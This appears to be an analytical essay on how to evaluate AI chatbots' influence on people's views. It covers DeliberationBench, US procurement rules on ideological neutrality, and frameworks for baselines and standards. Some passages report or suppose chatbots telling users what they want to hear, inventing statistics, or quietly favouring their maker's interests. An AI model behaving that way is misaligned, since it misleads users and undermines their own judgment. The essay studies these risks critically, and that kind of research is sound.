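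Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research that judged models' political slant by how users perceived it. Users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more of them trusted. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that, across about 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics, most models usually ended up near the middle. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. These findings are compatible, because a position in the middle of Swedish politics may be well to the left in the United States.

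### What the US government requires

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that models don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's responses unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

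The truth-seeking principle is a standard of accuracy. The neutrality principle is partly about equal treatment, but its rule for developers depends on their intentions. If a model leans left because of its training text and nobody intended this, it arguably complies with that rule. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency.

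The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images, which is inaccurate whatever one's politics. In other cases the two principles could conflict. For example, the order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI. A model that truthfully said a particular bank rejects black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances would be answering a factual question, but it might seem to be promoting a dogma.

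*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies and left out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, resources for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts like Anthropic's. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the government extends them. Hickok (2026) criticises them for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

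The rules have since diverged between agencies. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause that the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency, brought into effect in October 2026. An earlier draft banned embedding partisan or ideological judgments, but most of that language is gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test for bias and unsolicited ideological content, and can suspend a model at any time. In the same month, the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). None of these rules requires vendors to measure how a model changes its users' views.

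### Deliberative polls as a standard

DeliberationBench, the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, measures changes in users' views and judges them against a fair process, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, who then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organisers then survey them again. The result is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly.

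Average opinion often changes substantially in these polls, which would count against them under a standard of "no net shift". Hewitt and colleagues instead treat the shifts as a benchmark, because people who disagree about policy may still agree that taking part in such a poll is a reasonable way to change one's mind.

They took 65 policy proposals from four American polls:

| Poll | Participants | Subjects used |
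|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emissions targets and energy sources |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Ranked choice voting and voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

The proposals covered issues from a wealth tax to whether chatbots should be allowed to have romantic relationships with users. The researchers recruited 4,088 people in the United States and gave each of them one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

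The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of people said that talking to the model had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain it in the conversations too. The *p*-value (the probability of finding an association at least this strong by chance if there were really none) was 0.02 for the America in One Room proposals and 0.01 for the chatbot proposals. The control group showed no evidence of an association (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26, respectively).

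A weak association would have been harder to detect in the control group because its averages were noisier. It had about 1,000 people spread over 12 topics, or about 85 per topic, a third as many as in the discussion group. The discussion group's *p*-values make it unlikely that the conversations matched the polls by pure chance, but they don't measure how close the match was. The models could still have moved opinion in the opposite direction on many proposals.

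After the conversations, the standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, rose by 0.11 on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas deliberation in the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (*p* = 0.07), so it may not have come from discussing policy. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't significantly change after the conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a fellow citizen from the other party wouldn't do.

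### From similar shifts to legitimate influence

The argument from these results to a favourable verdict on the chatbots has three premises:

1. Deliberative polling is a legitimate way for political views to change.
2. People's views change in these polls for good reasons, such as learning relevant facts and hearing the other side.
3. If a chatbot moves views in similar directions, this is some evidence that its influence is legitimate too.

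Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the polls' legitimacy is open to question because experts choose what goes into the briefing materials. Two honest experts might disagree about whether a briefing on a wealth tax should discuss countries that abandoned one. Hewitt and colleagues also note that the method comes from Western liberal democracy, and that other traditions may have different ideas about what influence is desirable.

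Lynn Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that calm, reasoned discussion favours people who are already used to being listened to, so educated and high-status participants dominate. Fishkin and his co-authors tested for this in "Deliberative Distortions?" (2022), using 21 deliberative polls and 2,601 combinations of a discussion group and an issue. They found that groups did not routinely or strongly move towards the views of socially advantaged participants. This is better evidence about whether advantaged participants sway opinion than about whether participants respect each other, because a group's average opinion doesn't show whether anyone listened to the quieter members.

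Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that deliberation makes participants unlike everyone else. The rest of the public hasn't heard the arguments, she says, so expecting them to accept the participants' conclusions means expecting them to defer blindly. Fishkin claims only that the results have a "recommending force", meaning they advise the public without binding it. Lafont's objection applies less directly to DeliberationBench, because nobody is being asked to adopt a policy. But the benchmark does use the changed opinions of a few hundred people as a measure of how the opinions of millions of chatbot users should change.

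The best-known challenge to the second premise is Cass Sunstein's work on group polarisation. He collected evidence that people who discuss an issue often move further in the direction their group already leaned, partly because they hear more arguments on that side and partly to fit in. If this explained the shifts in deliberative polls, the shifts would be poor evidence of what informed people think. "Deliberative Distortions?" found slight moderation rather than polarisation. Sunstein suggested that deliberative polls might avoid polarisation because they use moderators and balanced materials and don't ask groups to reach a joint decision.

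It is also unclear which part of the process changes people's minds. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest, and reported in "When Does Deliberation Begin?" (2003) that jurors' views changed more while they were absorbing information than during their formal discussions. If that is true of deliberative polls, a chatbot that informs people well could reproduce many of the polls' shifts in opinion without discussion between citizens. It might not reproduce the narrowing of partisan gaps, which could depend on meeting people from the other party. DeliberationBench's results fit this explanation but don't establish it.

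The third premise seems the weakest, because different processes can move people in the same direction. Suppose a poll raised support for new nuclear plants because participants learned about their safety record, and a chatbot raised it equally by inventing statistics. The two shifts would match. The briefings and the models may also share a bias, since both draw on much the same expert writing, and a match would then show only that shared bias. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results don't imply similar mechanisms, and they advise against training models to match the polls. A model trained this way could learn to produce the right shifts by any method that worked.

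A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Polls go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. A chatbot might also move people the other way for a good reason, such as information that the briefing omitted. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences case by case, especially those that benefit the company that made the model. Such differences are a real concern here because more than half of the 65 proposals are about how chatbots should behave.

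So the benchmark is better for flagging possible problems than for ruling them out. If a model moved people strongly against the direction of a recent, well-run poll, its developers would have good reason to read the transcripts. A match is mildly reassuring, and more so if someone has also checked what the model said.

### When acceptable changes add up

Each individual change can meet all four standards even when the changes together harm the public. Suppose 10,000 people vote for a local judge. Without chatbots, the less experienced candidate would win 5,100 to 4,900. Two thousand voters ask the same chatbot to help them compare the candidates. It describes both accurately but happens to mention experience before sentencing records. This leads 150 people to switch to the more experienced candidate, who wins 5,050 to 4,950. Each of the 150 learned something true and had a sensible reason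 for switching, but a small choice about what to mention first decided the election.

People seem most likely to ask for help with this kind of race. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day touched on politics. Most people who asked about the election wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. For judicial races and ballot measures, though, requests for help comparing the options or choosing how to vote were far more common. A local newspaper's endorsement could also swing such a race, but readers would know about it, and the same newspaper wouldn't be advising voters in every other county.

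Relying on the same source can also make a public less reliable while making each member better informed. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be far more accurate than its members if their errors are independent. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right about which of two policies would create more jobs, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. If they all instead adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. Real voters' errors aren't independent even without a chatbot, since people follow the same parties and watch the same news, so the actual loss would be smaller.

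Competing chatbots would help make AI influence more neutral only if they affected people's views differently. In DeliberationBench, the six models had very similar effects, even though users rated the conversations quite differently. Variety among chatbots therefore doesn't yet seem to provide neutrality, at least for the models tested.

Chatbots could also divide people. Suppose supporters of a wealth tax rate it at 7 on average and an equal number of opponents rate it at 4. Each group asks a chatbot for the best case for its own view and gets an accurate, well-argued answer. Supporters move to 8 and opponents to 3, so the gap grows from 3 points to 5. The overall average stays the same, both sides got equal treatment, and everyone may have learned facts. These conversations would count as harmful only when compared with a fair process, such as a poll in which the two sides narrowed their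 differences. There is little evidence of this happening on a large scale. The partisan slant in ChatGPT's personalised answers was small, and the partisan gap in DeliberationBench hardly changed.

Public opinion can become more divided or more uniform without harm. Campaigners against slavery divided their countries, and doctors' current agreement about ulcers has made nobody worse off. To call a change in the distribution of opinion harmful, we need a baseline and a standard for the public as well as for each person. The baseline could be how divided people would have been if they had used search engines. The standard could be whether majorities get factual questions right, or whether opponents can still explain each other's reasons.

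These effects are hard to study by randomly assigning individuals, because people who use a chatbot talk to people who don't. Researchers could instead randomly choose whole towns, offer residents a chatbot designed to inform them about a ballot measure, and compare the spread of opinion and the votes with those in other towns. They would need the towns' consent, and the study might change the result of a real election.

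## Stating the baseline and standard in an evaluation

Suppose a city is debating whether to charge people for driving into its centre, and an evaluator wants to know how an AI assistant affects residents' views of the plan. On a scale from 0 to 10, residents' average support is 4.0 before they talk to the assistant and 6.0 a week later. The evaluator also randomly assigns similar residents to three alternatives. After the same week, average support is 4.5 among those who get no help, 6.5 among those who read a balanced briefing, and 5.0 among those who spend a weekend deliberating with other residents and experts.

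The residents who use the assistant and those who read the briefing also take a factual quiz about the plan, but the other two groups don't. The assistant's users score 50% beforehand and 62% a week later, while the people who read the briefing reach 70%.

The assistant's maker could correctly say that residents learned a lot from it, and a rival could correctly say that they would have learned more from a leaflet. Readers can see how both claims are true only if each comes with its baseline and standard, which the evaluator should write down before anyone sees the results.

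### A specification with eight entries

For the city, the evaluator might write:

| Entry | Choice |
|---|---|
| What is measured | Support for the charge, from 0 to 10, and the share of 20 factual questions answered correctly |
| In whom | Adult residents who agree to take part |
| Baseline | What residents would know after reading the balanced briefing |
| Standard | A higher quiz score is better. The change in support is reported but not judged |
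| Time of judgment | One week after the conversation |
| Threshold | Differences of less than 5 percentage points are negligible |
| Rule for combining people | The average score, with a count of people whose score fell |
| Who chose each, and why | The city council chose the baseline, because it already posts the briefing to every household. A panel of residents chose the standard, because they disagree about the charge but all want accurate information. The evaluator chose the rest, including the threshold, because 5 points is one question |

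Medical researchers already do something similar. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) explains that a clinical trial should define its "estimand", the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. An estimand has five parts: the population, the treatments compared, the endpoint (what is measured), the summary measure, and a plan for "intercurrent events". Examples of these events in guidance from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, include patients stopping the treatment, taking another one as well, or dying.

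Suppose a quarter of the assistant's users also read the briefing and score 74%, while the rest score 58%. The overall average of 62% describes how people score when a city offers them the assistant. The 58% is closer to how people score with the assistant alone, though people who don't look for a briefing may differ from those who do. The evaluator has to decide which of these the study should measure.

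An estimand has no entry for the standard, probably because doctors and patients mostly agree that longer survival or less pain is better. Residents disagree about whether more support for a road charge is better, so the specification needs to include the standard and who chose it.

### Choices that nobody wrote down

An evaluator who leaves the baseline or standard unstated still chooses one. The choice of control group, for example, sets the baseline. The assistant raises residents' support by 1.5 points compared with getting no help, but lowers it by 0.5 points compared with reading the briefing. In the DeepMind study of manipulation, the baseline was a set of one-sided information cards.

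A score usually sets both the standard and the rule for combining results across people. Suppose the 12-point rise in the quiz average came from 80% of users gaining 20 points and the other 20% losing 20. In the average, each point gained cancels a point lost by someone else, so a reader who sees only the average won't know that a fifth of users ended up worse informed.

A larger example is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten language models on 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric names a behaviour and classes it as desirable or undesirable. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second at avoiding undesirable behaviour when every conversation counts equally, but fourth when the same conversations are weighted so that every benchmark counts equally. An evaluation has to choose a weighting, because even simple pooling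 gives the most weight to whichever benchmark has the most metrics.

Cut-offs set the score a model needs for each letter grade on ImpactBench's public website. In one comparison, Luna gets a B− for a score of 0.71 while Claude Sonnet 5 gets a C+ for 0.69. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager could easily think the grades reflect a real difference between the models.

The name of a score can also hide a choice. If the evaluator calls the quiz result "understanding of the plan", residents who memorised 20 facts will seem to understand it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly criticises safety tests for using a narrow procedure to measure a broad concept. It argues that safety work has normative legitimacy only when it specifies what harm means in context. Judging hate speech, for example, requires knowing who is speaking and to whom.

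### Twenty verdicts on one assistant

The assistant's results differ from the four possible baselines as follows:

| | Starting point | No help | Balanced briefing | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | +2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quiz score | +12 points | Not measured | −8 points | Not measured |

We need a standard to decide whether these differences count as harm or benefit. The next table applies five standards and treats differences of less than 0.5 in support or less than 5 points on the quiz as neutral.

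| Standard | Starting point | No help | Balanced briefing | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support should match the baseline | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| More support is better | Benefit | Benefit | Harm | Benefit |
| Less support is better | Harm | Harm | Benefit | Harm |
| Closer to the deliberated view is better | Neutral | Harm | Benefit | Harm |
| A higher quiz score is better | Benefit | Undetermined | Harm | Undetermined |

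Under the fourth standard, the target is the view that residents reach by deliberating, 5.0. The assistant's users start 1.0 away from it and end 1.0 away on the other side, so by this standard they are no better or worse off than before. They would have ended 0.5 away with no help and 1.5 away after reading the briefing.

Changing the baseline from the starting point to the briefing reverses the verdict in three of the five rows. By the quiz standard, the assistant goes from a benefit to a harm. A campaigner for the charge should welcome the assistant when comparing it with the starting point, but should prefer the briefing, which would have won more support. An opponent should prefer the assistant to the briefing. If differences of less than 0.75 in support are treated as negligible, five of the verdicts become neutral, including all four about support in the briefing column.

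"The assistant improved residents' views" is what Alexandrova, in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls a mixed claim, meaning an empirical generalisation about something whose definition depends on a normative standard. Evaluators could try to remove the values by making every claim conditional, as in "if higher quiz scores are better, the assistant was worse than the briefing". Alexandrova argues that science should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them legitimately. Conditional claims work well for reporting results, but a council deciding whether to offer the assistant still has to decide whether higher quiz scores are better.

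### Four meanings of "neutral"

People call a change neutral for at least four different reasons:

- There is no difference from the baseline. By the fourth standard, residents were 1.0 from the deliberated view before and after using the assistant.
- There is a difference, but it is below the threshold.
- There is a large difference, but the standard gives it no value. To someone who cares only about accuracy, a two-point rise in support is neither good nor bad in itself.
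- Neither outcome is better, but they aren't equally good either, so the standard can't rank them.

The last possibility is the least familiar. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, discusses an argument for it, which she calls the small-improvement argument. Take a career as a lawyer and a career as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better as a career. Then:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one.
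2. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is better than the original legal career.
3. The legal career with an extra $1,000 is not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original two careers are not equally good.

If the two careers had been equally good, anything better than the first would also be better than the second, so adding $1,000 to the first would have made it better than the second. Chang requires all the comparisons to be in the same respect, here goodness as a career, because otherwise the premises might be about different things.

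Chang uses a simpler case to answer the objection that one career is better, or the two are equal, and we just can't tell which. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. She also judges that a slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what she could be ignorant of, because she is the authority on how they taste to her. A critic can accept this about drinks and still argue that we may be ignorant about careers, since people are often wrong about what would suit them.

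The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out other interpretations. Some philosophers think "better" is vague, so "law is better" is neither true nor false, just as "he is bald" may be neither when said of a man with thinning hair. Derek Parfit thought such options could be roughly equal. Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and argues that they can still be compared. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of tiny improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. It would be odd if one of those improvements made comparison with Mozart impossible.

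An evaluator can use the test without deciding who is right. Suppose the student who gave up law for carpentry can't say that either career is better, all things considered. If an extra £500 in pay would make carpentry clearly better, the careers were about equal. If it wouldn't, they probably can't be ranked by that standard, at least with what she knows.

The four meanings also have different consequences when changes add up. Changes that make no difference still make none when combined. But five shifts of 0.4 in the same direction, each below a threshold of 0.5, move support by 2.0. Changes between options that can't be ranked can also add up to a loss. Suppose one chatbot persuades someone to give up a legal career with the extra $1,000 to pursue philosophy, and another persuades her to return to law without the $1,000. Neither step made her worse off, but she has lost $1,000. An evaluator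 who labels both steps "neutral" and checks only the individual steps will miss a clear harm.

### Why "undetermined" needs its own label

Without a separate label for unclear cases, evaluators will tend to call them "neutral", and readers will take that as reassurance. In the city example, nobody knows whether the assistant's users know more than residents who had no help, so calling the result neutral would wrongly suggest that someone had compared the two groups.

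A verdict can be undetermined because the data are missing or too noisy. For example, if the estimated effect on support is +0.3 but the plausible range runs from −0.6 to +1.2, the true effect could be negligible or large enough to matter in either direction. More data would help in that case, but not if the standard doesn't rank the two outcomes or if nobody has agreed on a standard. It seems best to call all of these verdicts undetermined and give the reason, so that readers know whether the evaluator needs more data or a decision about values.

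The label also affects whether the assistant is approved. A council might approve the assistant if it has no harmful effects, so a verdict of "neutral" would be enough. If the verdict were "undetermined", the council would still have to decide whether to approve the assistant, reject it or postpone the decision.

### When the standards disagree

The evaluator could report every verdict. This hides nothing, and a reader who cares about accuracy can go straight to the quiz results. ImpactBench does this in part, by letting users of its website look up individual metrics and transcripts. But the council can't tell what to do from twenty verdicts, and the assistant's maker can quote the six verdicts of "benefit".

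The council could instead act only where all the standards give the same verdict. In the city this will never happen, because supporters and opponents of the charge disagree about every change in support. Leaving out those two standards helps a little. With deliberation or no help as the baseline, the two verdicts that the evaluator can reach are both "harm", and the third is undetermined. With the briefing as the baseline, the quiz and the deliberated view still lead to opposite verdicts. The rule also lets anyone who can add a standard block action. Kanwal and Tran similarly object that requiring every possible self to accept a policy often permits only inaction. Agreement among standards is more useful as a warning, because a developer can say little in defence of an assistant that does badly by every standard anyone has proposed.

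Weighting the standards always gives an answer, but someone has to set the exchange rate. Compared with the briefing, the assistant leaves residents 8 quiz points worse off but 0.5 closer to the deliberated view. If one point of closeness is worth *w* quiz points, the total is

0.5*w* − 8,

which is positive only if *w* is more than 16. Few people could say whether a point of closeness is worth 10 quiz points or 20, and the verdict depends on it.

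The remaining option is to let a legitimate body choose. *Can the science of well-being be value free?* argues that the legitimacy of well-being research depends on whether researchers make value judgments openly, include the relevant parties and pay attention to conflicts of values, rather than on whether they find the true theory of well-being. A randomly chosen panel of residents could meet these conditions better than the evaluator alone. The panel may still choose badly, and someone has to decide who sits on it and which standards it considers. If most members drive to work, they may prefer whichever standard makes the charge look unpopular, although this would be harder if they chose before the results were in.

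The city would probably do best to publish all the verdicts and have the panel choose in advance which one the council will act on. Weighting the verdicts makes sense only if someone is willing to defend how much each one counts against the others.

### A checklist for influence

Some frameworks already state many of their normative commitments. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, assume that influence is acceptable unless it has a property that makes it wrong, and they collect the properties that philosophers mention most often. The name stands for five groups of concerns:

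- Secrecy: the person isn't fully aware that someone intends to influence her, or by what means.
- Harm: the influence damages her in some way.
- Agency: it removes options, attaches costs or rewards to them, happens without consent, bypasses her reason, or is hard to resist.
- Privacy: it depends on using her information in ways she didn't expect, or on mass surveillance.
- Exogeneity: it puts someone else's interests above hers, or gives one group power over another.

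The last group covers cases that a test for harm would miss. If the city's assistant quietly favours the charge because its maker sells the toll cameras, residents may have a complaint even if the charge is good for them. On this view, the wrong is putting the company's interests ahead of theirs.

A development team can work through SHAPE's list of concerns and look for examples in its own product, as Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues intend. The list gives reasons why influence *might* be unethical, but SHAPE mostly avoids drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. It describes views about harm as contested and notes that secrecy can be kind, as when a physiotherapy robot hides a stroke patient's true progress to help her recover. SHAPE therefore supplies candidates for the "standard" entry, but no threshold and no rule for cases where the concerns conflict.

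It doesn't name a baseline either, though some items imply one. For example, influence "removes options" only relative to the options a person had before or would otherwise have had. If the assistant replaces the city's telephone helpline, a resident who dislikes chatbots has lost an option they had last year. But if the city was going to close the helpline anyway, the assistant hasn't taken away an option they would otherwise have had.

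### Coherence, endorsement, factual error and future options

Kanwal and Tran go further and write their commitments as constraints on a system's policy. One constraint limits how far the system may move people from a baseline, and they propose four others. They think a system should try to improve people's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy all five constraints.

**Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and basic values. Let *D* be the amount of conflict at time *t*, which depends on her preferences *θ*ₜ and her situation *s*ₜ. The constraint is

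Σₜ *γ*ᵗ*D*(*θ*ₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ *ε*,

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, can give later conflict less weight, and *ε* is the tolerance. One of their examples is a man who works to support his family but works so much that the family suffers.

Kanwal and Tran describe *ε* as the conflict a system may induce, but the formula counts all conflict, whatever its cause. Suppose the man's conflict would be 3 a week for ten weeks without help, and an assistant reduces it to 2. With no discounting, the total falls from 30 to 20. If the tolerance *ε* is 15, the assistant fails even though it helped him. Comparing the total with what would have happened without the assistant would fix this, but a system could still pass by talking him out of caring about his family, since that also removes the conflict.

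**Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied the person is when she looks back from the end. Her dissatisfaction is high if she would then prefer a "readily available" revision of what happened, so the baseline is the best alternative that someone considers readily available. A student who regrets her apprenticeship counts as dissatisfied if she could easily have deferred law school, but perhaps not if deferring would have required a special appeal. Bob, whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, would satisfy the constraint perfectly because he would look back without dissatisfaction.

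**Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors not grow. Write *e*(*b*) for the error in a belief *b* that affects the person's preferences. For every such belief, the expected error at the next step may not exceed the present one:

E[*e*(*b*ₜ₊₁)] ≤ *e*(*b*ₜ).

The baseline is what a resident believed a moment earlier, so the city's assistant doesn't fail merely because the briefing would have taught residents more. But the constraint is strict in that it applies to each belief separately. Suppose that for every hundred quiz answers, the assistant corrects 20 wrong ones and makes 8 right ones wrong, raising the number correct from 50 to 62. If those 8 include something that affects residents' support, such as how much exhaust fumes harm children, the assistant fails despite the better average. The rule would also stop a teacher from starting with a useful simplification that makes one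 belief temporarily less accurate. Kanwal and Tran restrict the rule to factual errors and advise caution where reliable evidence is limited.

**Empowerment under uncertainty** means that a system should preserve people's future options when it is unsure what they want. Other researchers often measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions affect what happens next, but Kanwal and Tran give no formula. They add that the options should include the ability to form new beliefs and preferences. A chatbot that followed this advice would have told the student about deferral before she gave up her place at law school. The advice is harder to apply when keeping options open has drawbacks. Someone who defers every year never becomes a lawyer or a carpenter, and a gambler may want fewer options.

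The four constraints differ in how much of the specification they fill in:

| Constraint | Baseline | Standard | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | None | Less conflict between a person's wants and values | A tolerance, with no value given |
| Reflective endorsement | A readily available alternative | The person's preferences at the end | A tolerance, with no value given |
| Epistemic integrity | Her beliefs at the previous step | Accuracy | No increase in expected error |
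| Empowerment under uncertainty | Not specified | More control over her own future | Stricter as uncertainty grows |

Kanwal and Tran present these as one possible set of constraints and acknowledge that the tolerances, distance measures and error estimates involve normative as well as empirical choices. An evaluator could not test a chatbot with the constraints as they stand, but would know from them what to decide first.

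### Benchmarks that state their standard

Several evaluations from 2026 state their commitments on baselines and standards and also report results, including Hewitt and colleagues' comparison with deliberative polls. *PluriHarms* (2026) aims to cover the full spectrum of human judgments about AI harm, rather than a single verdict on each case.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They add that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered, unless the lost skill was important for seeing the world accurately or living by her values. Because the paper states this exclusion, readers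 who think losing a skill is bad in itself can see where they disagree with it.

Sharma and colleagues can't usually observe what users value or what they do after a conversation, so they mostly rate each conversation's potential to disempower the user. A user who asks Claude whether to leave her husband, for example, may be handing over a judgment that should be hers, or checking a decision she has already made. The researchers found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but didn't measure how many people were harmed. The harm was clearer in some cases, such as when users sent messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

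ImpactBench gives more detail about its standard by publishing the criterion for each of its metrics. In one test, a simulated user was choosing between a dull, secure job and a better one far from family. The model GPT-5.6 Terra began with a framework for weighing the options, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer." Archiwaranguprok and colleagues count this as a failure because the model advocated a choice on the user's behalf. Someone who judges by whether people get the help they ask for would call it a success.

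The benchmark has no baseline for changes in people, since a language model plays the user and nobody's mind changes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that its scores are proxies, and that a model could pass a test of supporting agency without making anyone more autonomous. They had 19 outside experts review a sample of the tests. On four metrics that several experts rated, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time on whether a conversation passed. When asked whether the example conversations tested a metric adequately, the experts said yes in 20 of 33 assessments, no in 3, and were unsure in 10. Those figures are worth publishing beside the scores because they show how much a pass depends on who is judging.

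### Objections to writing it down

A specification can make arbitrary choices look scientific. For example, there is no deep reason to ignore a 4-point difference in the quiz but not a 6-point one. Exact figures can also mislead. In an ImpactBench benchmark on how models intrude on users' planning, all ten models scored 0.0% because none ever avoided the undesirable behaviours, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the criteria and judgments need checking before anyone blames the models.

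Choices of baseline and standard are just as arbitrary when they are left unwritten, and readers can't test them. A reader who knows that the threshold is 0.5 can ask whether the verdict would change at 0.75. Evaluators should try such alternatives themselves and report any verdict that changes. People who see only a letter grade will miss that report, so evaluators shouldn't publish a grade that depends on a tiny difference without its margin of error.

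Developers may also train models to do well on whatever the specification measures. A model trained to raise scores on the quiz could drill residents on the 20 answers. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use failures on such tests in training, which might improve models but would make the same tests less informative. Evaluators can keep some questions secret, replace them regularly and read the transcripts as well as the scores.

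Developers who don't write down a standard still train toward one, because they train on whatever data is easiest to collect, such as user ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them, so a company that relied on those ratings would probably be training toward a worse standard than one it had written down.

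Measuring preferences can change them. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that people's answers depend on whether they choose, rate or put a price on the options, and describe asking as an intervention. A resident who has never thought about the road charge may form an opinion because someone hands her a scale from 0 to 10. The evaluator can partly check for this by questioning some people only at the end. If, among residents who received no help, support is 4.5 for those who answered twice and 4.2 for similar residents who answered once, the first survey seems to have raised support by 0.3. But even a single question may shape the answer, so the evaluator should also vary the wording and mark the verdict as undetermined if it changes with the wording.

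The hardest objection to answer is that developers may choose the standard others judge them by. The assistant's maker would naturally prefer to compare quiz scores with the starting point, and could specify that comparison clearly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that commercial and political interests shape benchmarks even when most of the researchers mean well, so removing a few dishonest people wouldn't solve the problem. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that training a model on a written "constitution" favours some normative frameworks and marginalises others.

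Some developers publish unwelcome results. Two of the four researchers on the Claude study, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, and the team reported that potentially disempowering conversations seemed to become more common over the period it studied. But a company can stop publishing such studies at any time. Outside evaluators are better placed, though not entirely independent. ImpactBench comes mainly from universities and is open to proposals from anyone who can justify them, but Claude Opus 5 drafted its metrics for human experts to review and was also one of the ten models tested.

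The last entry in the specification, who chose each item and why, helps readers look for these conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them. It would help more if the developer didn't control the baseline, the standard and the threshold all at once. In the city, the council could set the baseline, a panel of residents could set the standard, and a university could rerun the study with a different briefing.
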